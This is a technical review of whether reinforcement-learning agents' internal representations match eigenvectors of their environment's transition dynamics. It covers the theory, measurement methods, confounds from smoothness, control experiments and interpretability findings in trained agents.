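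Training a network with the agent's actions as input can greatly change which patterns it keeps. If an agent flips one of two light switches at random at each step, nobody can predict whether switch 1 will be up after the next step without knowing the action. The pattern "switch 1 is up or down" then has an average eigenvalue of 0. Given the action, the prediction is certain. The eigenvalue is −1 if the agent flips switch 1 and 1 if it flips switch 2, so the average square is 1, the highest possible. A network trained without actions would therefore discard the position of each switch first, while one trained with actions would give it as high a priority as any other pattern.

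This gives some reason to hope that networks represent what an agent can control, and a reason not to compare them only with the policy-averaged P. But the theorem relies on strong assumptions, including that Tₐ is symmetric. If an action moves the agent from one state to another with some probability, repeating it must move the agent back with the same probability. Flipping a switch meets this condition but stepping right does not, so the theorem doesn't cover even the four-room corridor. Khetarpal and colleagues say that practical settings are unlikely to satisfy their assumptions, but they found that action-conditioned prediction gave better results overall in gridworlds and classic control tasks.

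### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the usual way to estimate values. It adjusts the estimate for the current state towards the reward plus γ times the current estimate for the next state, without waiting to see the whole return. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, asked which features result when a network learns many value functions at once. A matrix G lists an artificial reward in each column, and a linear layer W turns the features into value estimates ΦW. The loss is

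‖ΦW − stop-gradient(G + γPΦW)‖².

The simplest case has one artificial reward for each state, so G = I and the network effectively learns the successor representation. If all states are equally common, setting the update for W to zero gives W = (Φᵀ(I − γP)Φ)⁻¹Φᵀ, so the rows of W are combinations of the features. Setting the update for Φ to zero as well gives (I − γP)Φ = ΦC for some small matrix C. The features therefore span an invariant subspace wherever learning stops.

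Many invariant subspaces exist, but Le Lan and colleagues prove that most of them are unstable. If P has a full set of real eigenvectors, the span of any d of them is unstable to small disturbances, except the span of the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The ranking uses the real part of the eigenvalue, not its absolute value, so TD learning discards the alternating pattern first, as the SR does. This does not prove that training reaches the span of the top d eigenvectors, since it could also diverge.

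The training target affects which patterns the latent states represent. Monte Carlo training fits the whole return directly, which leads to singular vectors of M. For the walker that always steps right, the singular vectors over starting states put the rooms in order, whereas eigenvectors don't. When P is symmetric, Monte Carlo and TD training give the same result. A third method keeps the TD loss but removes the stop-gradient. With one reward per state, every set of d independent features then achieves the same minimum loss, so the objective doesn't favour any of them.

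| training objective | patterns it favours | three features in the random walker's corridor |
|---|---|---|
| self-prediction | eigenvectors of P, largest absolute eigenvalues | constant, end to end, alternating |
| TD, one reward per state | eigenvectors of P, largest real parts | constant, end to end, ends against middle |
| Monte Carlo, one reward per state | singular vectors of M, largest singular values | constant, end to end, ends against middle |
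| TD without stop-gradient, one reward per state | none | any three independent patterns |

Complex eigenvalues can prevent TD features from settling. Le Lan and colleagues give the example of three states that the agent always cycles through in the same order. The eigenvectors are the constant pattern and a complex pair, which spans a plane of real patterns. A network with two features can represent the constant pattern and only one direction in that plane, so its features keep rotating. Value estimates are unaffected because the weights rotate to compensate, but the rotation makes a single checkpoint misleading, since two equally capable checkpoints of the same network could have different main directions. A third feature would solve the problem in this example.

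### Joint-embedding prediction and Gaussian worlds

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) also predict in latent space, but some prevent collapse by controlling the distribution of the latent vectors instead of using a stop-gradient. LeJEPA, for example, pulls together the latent vectors of related observations, such as nearby frames of a video, while forcing the vectors as a whole to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proved that LeJEPA recovers the true state in one class of environments.

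In their Gaussian world, the state z is a list of N independent Gaussian variables, which might be positions or speeds. An unknown function, as nonlinear as you like, turns z into an observation. The state moves according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive states. The network sees only observations, but its output is some function h(z) of the true state. Training minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² subject to h(z) being standard Gaussian. Since the constraint fixes the variance, this is the same as maximising the correlation between h(z) and h(z′).

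The proof is an eigenvector argument. The transition operator of this world has the Hermite polynomials as its eigenfunctions, and the polynomial of degree d has eigenvalue ρᵈ. The first two cases are easy to check for a single variable. The expected value of z′ given z is ρz. For the degree-2 polynomial z² − 1, the expected value one step later is ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1, which equals ρ²(z² − 1). Any output of the network with mean 0 and variance 1 is a sum of such pieces, with shares of variance w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and its correlation across a step is

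w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1 and ρ is less than 1, so the sum is largest when w₁ = 1. With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear output has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic has 0.855. The optimal network is therefore linear in the true state, and the Gaussian constraint makes it a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so h(z) = Qz with Q orthogonal.

Here too, the objective identifies a span, not individual directions. All N state variables have the same eigenvalue ρ, so nothing distinguishes them from their linear combinations. As a result, *DSReg* (2026) points out, each learned variable can still blend several physical factors. Those factors would need to be separated to control one object or monitor one factor.

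Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds whose variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and move by a deterministic step plus independent noise. If every optimal representation of such a world is linear in the state, the state must be Gaussian. In non-Gaussian worlds of this class, the slowest eigenfunction of each variable still always rises or always falls with that variable, but not linearly. The corridor shows a similar effect, although its states are discrete. Its end-to-end eigenvector is 0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92, which keeps the rooms in order but makes the gaps at the ends smaller than the gap in the middle. So a network can match the eigenfunctions of its environment perfectly and still distort the underlying coordinates.

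Their planning theorem applies when the learned latent space is a perfect rotation of the true one. Suppose a planner looks for the lowest-cost sequence of actions, and rotating the coordinates leaves the costs unchanged, as with straight-line distance to a goal when the goal rotates too. Then the best plan in the learned space is also the best plan in the true space and has the same cost. The theorem assumes the planner is given the correct effects of each action in the learned coordinates. It doesn't show that an agent learns those effects in training, or that an agent with such a representation plans.

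In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, recovery was almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variance that a linear fit explains) above 0.999 for up to 2,048 state variables. A more informative experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When trained on images of the arm at joint angles drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the network recovered the angles with an R² of 0.95. Klindt and colleagues then trained it on the movements of a reinforcement-learning policy, which is the kind of data an interpretability researcher will usually have. The true angles now explained at most half of the variance in the latent vectors, although a linear readout could still recover each angle with an R² of about 0.8 in the best case. Plans made in this latent space took longer routes. The policy's data broke several assumptions at once, including the Gaussian distribution and the equal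 speeds of the two joints, so it's hard to say which mattered most.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to predictors that see actions, in worlds where z′ = Az + Ba + noise. The result requires two conditions, the first of which rules out state variables that change at very different speeds. If successive values of one variable have a correlation of 0.99 and those of another 0.9, the square of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.98 and is easier to predict than the fast variable itself. A network with room for two outputs might then represent the slow variable and its square, and omit the fast variable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the paper's experiments accuracy declined gradually, with no sudden failure at the point where the condition stops holding.

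The second condition is that the agent's actions vary even when the state doesn't. If the policy always chooses a = Kz, the data determine only the combined effect A + BK, so training can't separate the environment's dynamics from the effect of the agent's actions. A little randomness in the actions makes the separation possible but unreliable. If the random part of the action has standard deviation σ, a predictor's error on other actions can be 1/σ² times its error on the policy's own, which is a factor of 100 for σ = 0.1. Reinforcement learning tends to make policies less random as they improve, so a world model trained on a skilled agent's behaviour may predict the effects of other actions badly even if it is accurate for the actions the agent usually takes.

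*Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (Jang and Ryoo, 2026) applied this Gaussian picture to networks that others had trained with LeWorldModel, an action-conditioned relative of LeJEPA. Their latent vectors have 192 dimensions, far more than the tasks need, and the Gaussian constraint fills the spare ones with noise. Jang and Ryoo fitted a linear map to the latent transitions, kept only the directions it predicted most reliably, and measured distance to the goal in those directions. Success rose by up to 54.7 percentage points on two-dimensional navigation tasks, but only a little on a pushing task and two robot-arm tasks. The navigation results suggest that a few predictable directions carried the agent's position, and that the noise had about as much variance as the signal.

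### Clusters as eigenfunctions

An environment with parts that the agent can't travel between has several eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1. If a wall split the corridor in half, the pattern that is 1 in the left half and 0 in the right would never change along any path. *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why JEPAs trained on time series tend to sort them by type without labels. If each series stays in one regime forever, the indicator of that regime is an eigenfunction of the Koopman operator with eigenvalue 1. An encoder that outputs these indicators, with a predictor that leaves them unchanged, has zero loss.

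They tested this on 18 kinds of synthetic signal, such as sine waves, trends and random processes. When they grouped the latent vectors into 18 clusters, 65.48% belonged to the most common signal type in their cluster. For an autoencoder with the same encoder, trained to reconstruct its input, the figure was 38.81%. They also trained a version with a linear predictor that ended within 2.34% of the identity matrix, as the theory predicts, but that predictor had started as the identity. A predictor with random starting values reached the same low loss with a dense matrix unlike the identity, and the latent vectors still formed clusters. The objective had again determined a subspace, but the directions within it depended on the predictor's starting values.

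The theorem doesn't explain why the network separates the regimes instead of collapsing to a constant output, which also has eigenvalue 1 and zero loss. The loss alone can't explain the separation, so something else about the training process must prevent collapse, perhaps a mechanism like the one Tang and colleagues describe.

### When a few eigenvectors are enough

All this assumes that a small set of patterns is worth having. *Shift Before You Learn* (Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere, 2025) showed that the SR does not have low rank, contrary to a common justification for this assumption. A few patterns therefore cannot reproduce it almost exactly. Every singular value of M is at least 1/(1 + γ), however large the environment, because the sum for M starts with the identity matrix, which gives every pattern equal weight. For γ = 0.9 this minimum is 0.53, and the smallest singular value in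 the corridor is 0.61.

Their solution is to skip the first k steps and use PᵏM, the shifted successor measure. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ then has weight λᵏ/(1 − γλ), so patterns that fade quickly drop out. The k needed depends on how quickly the agent mixes within a region, meaning how soon its position there stops depending on where it started, and not on how quickly it mixes across the whole environment. Suppose there are four rooms with a door between each neighbouring pair, and a random walker mixes quickly within a room but seldom finds a door. After enough steps to mix within a room, four patterns describe Pᵏ almost exactly. In a favourable case with n states, mixing within a room takes on the order of log n steps, while mixing across all four rooms takes on the order of n log n.

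You can tell from those four patterns which room the agent is in, but very little about where it is in the room. A few low-frequency eigenvectors can therefore summarize very well where an agent might be much later but predict its next few moves poorly. Dubail and colleagues saw both effects in a maze with 104 positions. When they knew the successor measure exactly, skipping some steps improved a low-rank agent's ability to reach goals. When they had to learn it from data, long shifts hurt performance, and with 40 patterns a shift of three steps worked best.

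### Objectives that give no such guarantee

The TD theorem needs a separate reward for every state, or at least a wide variety of rewards, but an ordinary agent has only one. Le Lan and colleagues show more generally that TD features settle on invariant subspaces of MGGᵀ when all states are equally common. With a single reward r, this matrix is Mrrᵀ, which turns every pattern into a multiple of Mr, the value function. The objective therefore singles out only the value function. In the corridor with a reward in room 4, the value function happens to put the rooms in order. But a reward in the middle of a longer corridor would give the same value to rooms equally far from it on opposite sides, so the objective would not train the network to tell them apart.

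Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely, constrain the latent states even less. If the reward is in room 4, the best action in every room is to step right, so a policy network could give all four rooms identical activations and still act optimally. Many agents, including the Crafter agent, train a policy and a value estimate on shared features. Those features must then support the value function too, but they still don't have to encode the eigenvectors. The Crafter agent's reward depends on a lot of the game, so its network may need a rich representation, but no theorem guarantees that this representation follows the transition matrix.

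Reconstruction fails for a different reason. An autoencoder learns to compress and restore one observation at a time, so shuffling the frames wouldn't change its loss, even though it would destroy all information about transitions. If every room in the corridor had unrelated wallpaper, the network would arrange the rooms by wallpaper. It might still reproduce the end-to-end pattern by accident in a corridor where neighbouring rooms looked alike. World models such as Dreamer combine reconstruction with predicting the next latent vector, which does depend on transitions, but the theorems don't cover this combination.

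### Where real agents depart from the proofs

Tang et al. and Le Lan et al. let each state's features change independently, as in a lookup table. In a real network, an update for one room also changes the activations for every room that looks similar. Klindt et al. allow any nonlinear network, but only by analysing the best possible solution with unlimited data, so their analysis doesn't show whether training finds that solution.

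The proofs also assume a fixed policy. A learning agent's policy keeps changing, and P changes with it, so the features must keep adjusting and may still reflect earlier policies when training ends. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats dependence on the policy as a defect of both the SR and the Laplacian. It recommends the singular vectors of the full table p(s′ | s, a), which has a separate row for each state-action pair and doesn't depend on a policy. Agents built on such features matched or outperformed leading alternatives on more than 20 control tasks. But these agents use objectives designed to find the singular vectors, so their success doesn't show that ordinary training finds them.

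Partial observation is probably the hardest of these problems. Tang and colleagues suggest replacing states with histories, so that P gives the probability of moving from one history to the next. But histories only get longer, so the agent can never return to an earlier one. This means P can't be symmetric, as with the corridor walker that always steps right. To recover a walk with useful eigenvectors, the network first has to merge histories that lead to the same future, and none of these theorems shows that training will do so.

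## How to compare an agent's activations with the eigenvectors

No theorem guarantees that an ordinary agent's latent states follow the eigenvectors, so a researcher has to measure the agreement in each network, and the resulting score is harder to interpret than to calculate.

### The procedure

1. **Choose the states and the reference policy.** In a gridworld, the states can be the agent's positions. The reference policy can be a uniform random walk or the agent's own policy. The researcher should choose one before seeing any scores, or report both.
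2. **Obtain the eigenvectors.** If the walk isn't reversible, symmetrise it first. Discard the constant eigenvector.
3. **Record the activations.** Put the agent in each state several times and average its activations. If the network has a memory, its activations also depend on how it got there, and the average hides this, so the spread between visits is worth reporting too.
4. **Compare** the two sets of patterns, using a measure that ignores irrelevant differences such as sign.
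5. **Repeat the comparison with controls**, such as an untrained network or the eigenvectors of a different environment.
6. **Intervene.** Change the activations along the matching directions and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected.

### Learning the eigenvectors of a large environment

In a small environment, a standard routine can compute the eigenvectors exactly from the transition matrix. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) reports that the computation required is proportional to the cube of the number of states, so doubling the number of states requires eight times as much computation. For an agent that sees screen images, nobody can list the states, so a second neural network has to learn the eigenvectors from recorded transitions.

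Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, trained such a network with the graph-drawing objective. The network has d outputs f₁, …, f_d for each state, and training minimises

G = ½ E[ Σₖ (fₖ(s) − fₖ(s′))² ],

the average squared change in the outputs over a transition from s to s′. Constant outputs would make G zero, so the outputs must also be orthonormal: each has an average square of 1, and the average product of any two is 0. Wu and colleagues enforce this with a penalty that pushes apart the outputs for randomly chosen pairs of states. The smallest possible G is the sum of the d smallest eigenvalues of the (symmetrised) Laplacian, and the network reaches it when its outputs span the corresponding eigenvectors.

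This objective, like most of the training objectives described earlier, determines only the span, because rotating all the output vectors leaves the distances between them unchanged. In the four-room corridor with d = 2, G is 0.293 for the constant and end-to-end patterns and for any rotation of the pair. Wu and colleagues therefore evaluated their networks by the subspace each network had learned.

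A subspace is enough for some comparisons, but not for checking whether an agent's network favours the smoothest patterns. In *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) removed the ambiguity by giving each output a different weight, the largest on the first. If the weights are 2 and 1 in the corridor, a pair rotated by an angle θ scores 0.293(1 + sin²θ). Mixing the patterns now raises the score, which is lowest at θ = 0, where the first output is the constant pattern.

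Wang and colleagues measured success by the absolute cosine similarity between each output and its eigenvector, averaged over ten outputs. Their method scored between 0.78 and 0.99 in two gridworlds and two continuous environments, while the original objective scored between 0.22 and 0.31. A network that finds exactly the right ten-dimensional subspace but rotates it at random has an expected score of about 0.26, so the low scores don't mean that the original objective failed.

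Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that the outputs are exactly orthonormal, but a penalty enforces this only approximately. *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (Gomez, Bowling and Machado, 2023) proves that gradient descent on either objective can settle only at points that violate the constraints, and it may end with mixtures of eigenvectors. The results also depend on the strength of the penalty. Researchers had tuned it by comparing the outputs with the true eigenvectors, which isn't possible when these are unknown.

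An alternative, the augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective (ALLO), in effect finds one eigenvector at a time. The first output doesn't have to be orthogonal to any other, so it converges to the smoothest pattern. The second must be orthogonal to the first, and a stop-gradient prevents this constraint from changing the first. Each later output is constrained in the same way by all the earlier ones. Instead of relying on the penalty alone, ALLO adds adjustable multipliers, whose final values also give the eigenvalues.

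Gomez and colleagues tested ALLO in 12 grid environments. When the network received the agent's coordinates, its average cosine similarity with the true eigenvectors was above 0.99 in 11 environments and 0.84 in the other. With Wang and colleagues' objective, the average ranged from 0.30 to more than 0.99. When the network received images, ALLO exceeded 0.99 in only six environments and scored as low as 0.62, and in some runs the outputs collapsed to a constant. A researcher who uses ALLO where the true eigenvectors are unknown should therefore train it several times. If the runs disagree, at least some of them are wrong, though runs that agree could also be wrong.

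### Eigenfunctions from Atari screens

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) used ALLO in a much harder setting. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns eigenfunctions from screen images while still learning to play. It learns six, discards the constant one, and trains two options for each of the other five. One option earns reward for increasing the eigenfunction's value and the other for decreasing it.

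The slowest patterns on a game screen may have nothing to do with the agent's actions. A timer counts down whatever the agent does, so an option could earn reward just for waiting. To discourage this, Lintunen and Machado also trained the network to predict, from two screens in the same episode, which action the agent took at the earlier one. This encourages the network to encode what the agent can affect. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when choosing states, because an eigenvector may describe a timer if the state includes one.

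On ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty, Wayfarer outperformed two established model-free agents and matched DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4. Within the first 6% of training on Private Eye, a detective game, the option for the smoothest eigenfunction learned to reach a gun that the player needs. Reaching it takes about 600 correct decisions in a row.

That is good evidence that the learned function captures something about the game's large-scale layout. It is weaker evidence than a cosine similarity of 0.99 would be, because any function that kept rising on the way to the gun would have produced a similar option. Wayfarer's policy also changes throughout training, so its eigenfunctions don't correspond to a single fixed policy. A researcher who wants a reference for comparing another agent could record transitions under one policy and train ALLO on those.

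Even with a fixed policy, a learned reference contains errors. *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the sources of error in a learned Laplacian representation and reports finding no earlier analysis of the total error. A poor match between an agent and a learned reference may therefore come from errors in the reference.

### Four ways to measure agreement

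Let Z be a table of activations with one row z(s) for each of the n states and one column for each unit, and let V hold k non-constant eigenvectors as orthonormal columns. We subtract the mean from each column of Z. If the reference walk visits some states more than others, we weight the states accordingly. Four measures are useful for comparing Z with V.

**Regression** predicts each eigenvector vᵢ from the activations. The score is the share of variance explained by the best weights w:

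R²ᵢ = 1 − min_w ‖vᵢ − Zw‖² / ‖vᵢ‖².

**Principal angles** compare two subspaces. Let the columns of U be the first k principal components of Z, as orthonormal patterns over states. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the k principal angles θ₁, …, θₖ. The subspaces are identical if every angle is 0° and orthogonal if every angle is 90°.

**Distance correlation** asks whether states that are far apart in the activations are also far apart in the eigenvectors. It is the correlation, over all pairs of states s and t, between

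‖z(s) − z(t)‖ and ‖v(s) − v(t)‖,

where v(s) is row s of V.

**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) compares the overall pattern of similarities between states. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖ZᵀV‖² / (‖ZᵀZ‖ ‖VᵀV‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1.

These measures can disagree completely. Imagine a network in the corridor with two units. One encodes the end-to-end pattern, and the other encodes the alternating pattern with ten times the amplitude. If the end-to-end pattern is the only reference eigenvector, the scores are:

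| measure | what it ignores | score |
|---|---|---|
| regression | sign, rotation, the scale of each direction | R² = 1 |
| principal angles | sign, rotation, scale among the k components kept | 90° |
| distance correlation | sign, rotation, overall scale | −0.71 |
| CKA | sign, rotation, overall scale | 0.01 |

Regression gives a perfect score because a linear readout can recover the pattern however faint it is. The other measures give poor scores because the pattern isn't among the main directions of the activations. The proposal to read world models through eigenvectors is about those main directions, so a high R² alone doesn't support it. But a faint pattern might still control the agent's behaviour even when CKA is low.

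Regression can also usually fit any pattern perfectly when the network has as many units as there are states, so a good fit is then meaningless. The researcher should fit the weights on some states and test them on others. Holding out whole regions is best, because a state's value can be almost entirely predicted from its immediate neighbours.

For principal angles, the chance level is the average squared cosine between a random k-dimensional subspace and the reference, which is k/(n − 1). With k = 10 eigenvectors and n = 100 states, this is about 0.10.

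The last two measures depend on how the researcher scales the eigenvectors. If the activations are exact copies of the rows of the corridor's successor representation with γ = 0.9, the three non-constant patterns have weights of 2.75, 1 and 0.61. CKA against the same three patterns with equal weights is only 0.68, although all the principal angles are 0°. Gomez and colleagues mention another scaling, based on the eigenvalues, that makes the distance between two states correspond to the square root of the travel time between them. A researcher who tries several scalings and reports only the best will overstate the agreement.

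### Repeated eigenvalues in a square room

None of these four measures matches individual units to individual eigenvectors. Such matching would be a mistake even if each unit had a clear pattern, as a square room illustrates.

In a room of four squares by four, a walker moves north, south, east or west at random, staying put if it hits a wall. Each step is a step of the corridor walk, taken east–west or north–south with equal probability. The end-to-end pattern from east to west therefore has eigenvalue ½(0.707 + 1) = 0.854, and so does the pattern from north to south. Any weighted sum of the two also has this eigenvalue, including a slope from one corner to the opposite corner, so the eigenvalue doesn't determine the pattern's direction.

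Suppose one unit in the agent's network becomes steadily more active from the south-west corner to the north-east corner. If the software returns the east–west and north–south patterns, the unit has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each. If it returns the two diagonal patterns, which are equally correct, the similarities are 1 and 0. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from which eigenvectors the software returned.

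The solution is to treat eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue as a group and compare only the subspace they span. The number of eigenvectors used, k, must not split a group. In this room, the largest eigenvalues after the constant pattern's are 0.854 (twice), 0.707, and 0.5 (twice), so k can be 2, 3 or 5 but not 1 or 4. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause almost the same problem. In a room of 20 by 21 squares, the two slopes have eigenvalues of 0.9938 and 0.9944, so a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can mix the two slopes.

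The guarantees for learned eigenvectors also don't cover repeated eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues assume distinct eigenvalues in their uniqueness theorem, and Gomez and colleagues make the same assumption in their proof that ALLO settles on the correct eigenvectors. ALLO scored 0.84 in a grid of four symmetrical rooms with several repeated eigenvalues, so the network may have found the right subspace but rotated the eigenvectors within each group that shares an eigenvalue. Repeated eigenvalues can't be the whole explanation for the score, though, because a single-room grid also has them and ALLO scored 0.99 there.

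### Why smooth activations look like eigenvectors

The most serious problem is that low-frequency eigenvectors are smooth, and many other quantities are too. If a lamp at one end of the corridor gives the rooms brightness 4, 3, 2 and 1, a unit that only measures brightness has a correlation of 0.997 with the end-to-end eigenvector.

This isn't peculiar to the corridor. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) includes a general bound. If f is any pattern over the states, the squared error of reconstructing it from the first k eigenvectors is at most

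(roughness of f) / λₖ,

where the roughness sums the squared differences between linked states, and λₖ is the k-th smallest Laplacian eigenvalue. Engineers welcome this result, but for interpretability it's a warning. The bound applies to every smooth pattern, whether it comes from learned dynamics, from the lighting, or from a blurry camera.

Principal component analysis adds to the problem by producing waves from smooth data. Suppose some rooms form a ring, and the similarity between two rooms' activations depends only on how far apart they are. The eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are then sine and cosine waves, as they are for any matrix whose entries depend only on distance around the ring. The transition matrix of a random walker on the ring is also such a matrix, so the network's principal components match its eigenvectors even if the network has learned nothing about how the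 walker moves. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) finds the same connection with waves in physical systems on regular grids.

Neuroscientists have had this problem with brain recordings. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Maxwell Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations", wave-like principal components that appear in data without any underlying oscillation. Smoothness in time or space is enough to produce them, and so are time-shifted copies of one signal. Very different datasets can therefore have similar principal components. In a room with no obstacles, the low-frequency eigenvectors are also waves, so a good match is almost no evidence that the agent has learned the dynamics.

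Activations recorded along a path can also agree with the eigenvectors spuriously, because two quantities that both drift slowly will often correlate over a short recording. Economists have the same problem with persistent data, and Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, advise always comparing an analysis of the levels with one of the differences. For an agent, this means also testing whether the change in activations from one step to the next predicts the change in the eigenvectors' values. Shared drift affects this test much less, although the lamp in the corridor would still pass it.

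### Controls that separate dynamics from smoothness

To separate the explanations, a researcher needs an environment where they make different predictions, and the simplest way to get one is to add walls. In a two-room gridworld that Wu and colleagues use, an agent rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to a goal behind a wall can get stuck at the wall. The Laplacian's eigenvectors, however, put the two sides of the wall far apart.

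But adding a wall doesn't guarantee a good test. In a corridor of eight rooms folded into a hairpin, rooms 1 to 4 form one row, and rooms 5 to 8 run back the other way beneath them. Room 1 is directly above room 8, but a wall separates them, and the journey between them takes seven steps. If a network encodes only the rooms' map coordinates, its activations contain no information about the wall. Regression on those coordinates still explains 82% of the variance of the smoothest non-constant eigenvector, because that eigenvector is positive in one row and negative in the other. It explains 99% of the next eigenvector but only 10% of the third. A researcher who looked at only the first two could easily conclude that the network had encoded the wall.

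Comparing eigenvectors from **rival graphs** makes this check systematic. The researcher computes one set of eigenvectors for the real environment, another for the same map without its walls, and perhaps a third for a graph that links states with similar images. If the network has learned the dynamics, the real environment's eigenvectors should fit its activations best. The researcher can calculate the principal angles between these sets before training any agent. If all the angles are small, the experiment can't distinguish the graphs and needs a different map.

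Running the same regression on **other networks** shows how much of the score comes from the images. An untrained network with the same architecture often gives similar outputs for similar images, so its activations can be smooth without any learning. An autoencoder trained on the same images in shuffled order is a stricter control, because it has learned to represent the images without seeing the transitions. The regression should also be run on the raw pixels, following Li and colleagues' requirement that a simple function of the input not already provide the supposed world model.

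A **shuffle** test usually reassigns the activations to states at random and recomputes the score many times. This destroys the activations' smoothness as well as their match with the eigenvectors, so the brightness unit would easily score higher than the shuffled activations. A fairer comparison uses artificial patterns that are random but as smooth over the map as the real activations.

A more direct approach is to keep the images the same and change the dynamics. One group of agents could train in a maze with a working door, and another in the same maze with a door that looks identical but never opens. If each maze's eigenvectors fit the agents trained in that maze better than the agents trained in the other, similarity between images can't explain the difference. But the two groups will also spend their time in different places, which can change what their networks represent. Testing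 every network on the same set of states, and training control networks on matched numbers of visits to each state, would help rule this out.

All these controls concern where a match comes from. Whether the agent uses the matching pattern is a separate matter, and finding out requires **causal interventions**. Suppose regression in the corridor gives weights w that recover the end-to-end pattern from the activations. To make the network's activations in room 1 resemble those in room 4, the researcher can replace z with

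z + (v(4) − v(1)) w / ‖w‖²,

which changes the readout by exactly v(4) − v(1), from 0.92 to −0.92. If the agent relies on this direction to know where it is, it should now act as it normally does in room 4. A change of the same size in a random direction serves as the control, since any large disturbance can alter behaviour.

A positive result is much stronger evidence than a correlation, especially if the agent makes the particular mistake that the eigenvector predicts. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the agent may not use the pattern or may have a second copy of its position elsewhere in the network. The edit could also produce activations that never occur in normal play, and it's hard to predict how any network will respond to those.

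## What has been found inside trained networks

Few published tests seem to compare an ordinary agent's activations with the eigenvectors of its environment while controlling for smoothness. Agents whose designers supply the eigenvectors, like those of Côté-Gauthier and colleagues, can't be used for such a test. Researchers who have looked inside ordinary agents have mostly searched for other things, such as the agent's position or symmetries of the task. The sharpest comparisons with eigenvectors come from transformers (the type of network behind language models) that were trained to predict sequences, without any reward.

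### Two agents that solve the same maze differently

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two standard agents on a maze in which reaching the goal takes six two-way choices. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Both agents learned to solve the maze from the same top-down images, and their networks had the same architecture up to the output layers.

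The researchers then measured how similar each network's activations were for two kinds of state pairs. In the first, the states are equivalent under a symmetry of the task, meaning that swapping them and relabelling the actions to match leaves every reward and transition unchanged. In the second, the states share the same best action. DQN had similar activations for equivalent states but not for states that shared a best action, while PPO showed the opposite pattern.

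The two kinds of pairs overlap too little to explain this. About 30% of all pairs share a best action, and only 5% of those are equivalent. The difference between DQN and PPO could have come from their data, since DQN learns from stored past experience and PPO learns from its current behaviour. To check, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent, Deep SARSA, which learns values as DQN does but from current behaviour. In a smaller version of the maze, its activations followed the symmetry, as DQN's did. The learning objective therefore seems to matter more than how the agent collects its data.

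A longer corridor of five rooms, with the goal in room 3 and a uniform random walk as the reference policy, shows what these results imply for eigenvectors. Rooms 1 and 5 are equivalent because each is two steps from the goal, but their best actions are opposite.

| pattern | rooms 1 to 5 | correlation with smoothest eigenvector | correlation with next eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoothest non-constant eigenvector | 0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59, −0.95 | 1 | 0 |
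| next eigenvector | 0.81, −0.31, −1, −0.31, 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| steps to the goal | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.99 |
| best action (right = 1, left = −1) | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 | 0.97 | 0 |

A network that encoded only the best action would match the smoothest eigenvector almost perfectly, even though it would not represent how far apart any two rooms are. One that encoded only the distance to the goal would not match it at all. In a maze with many turns, encoding only the best action is less likely to produce a match, because the same action is best in places far from one another.

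DQN's activations fit the theory that, for an agent with a single reward, temporal-difference learning singles out only the value function. They are evidence against the idea that ordinary training generally favours the smoothest eigenvectors, since some of those eigenvectors have to separate equivalent states that are far apart. But the study reports average similarities, which could miss a weaker eigenvector pattern.

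The difference between the agents also appeared in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and in the video game Pong, although the symmetry signal in Pong was weak. When Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game and then another, DQN usually benefited from the first game, while PPO gained nothing or did worse. They point out that this is only a correlation between an agent's representation and how well it transfers. Still, it's a reason not to assume two agents are interchangeable just because they score equally well on their training task.

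### An agent that remembers where it has been

The maze images showed the whole state, so those agents didn't need a memory. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents that do need one. Their environment, ForageWorld, is an arena of 96 by 96 squares, but the agent sees only a 9-by-11 window at a time. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and the layout changes every episode. The agent is a recurrent network trained with PPO, and its 512 memory units carry information from one step to the next.

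The agents first explored in widening loops, then returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. They preferred patches where they had eaten less often. Agents without recurrent memory performed much worse.

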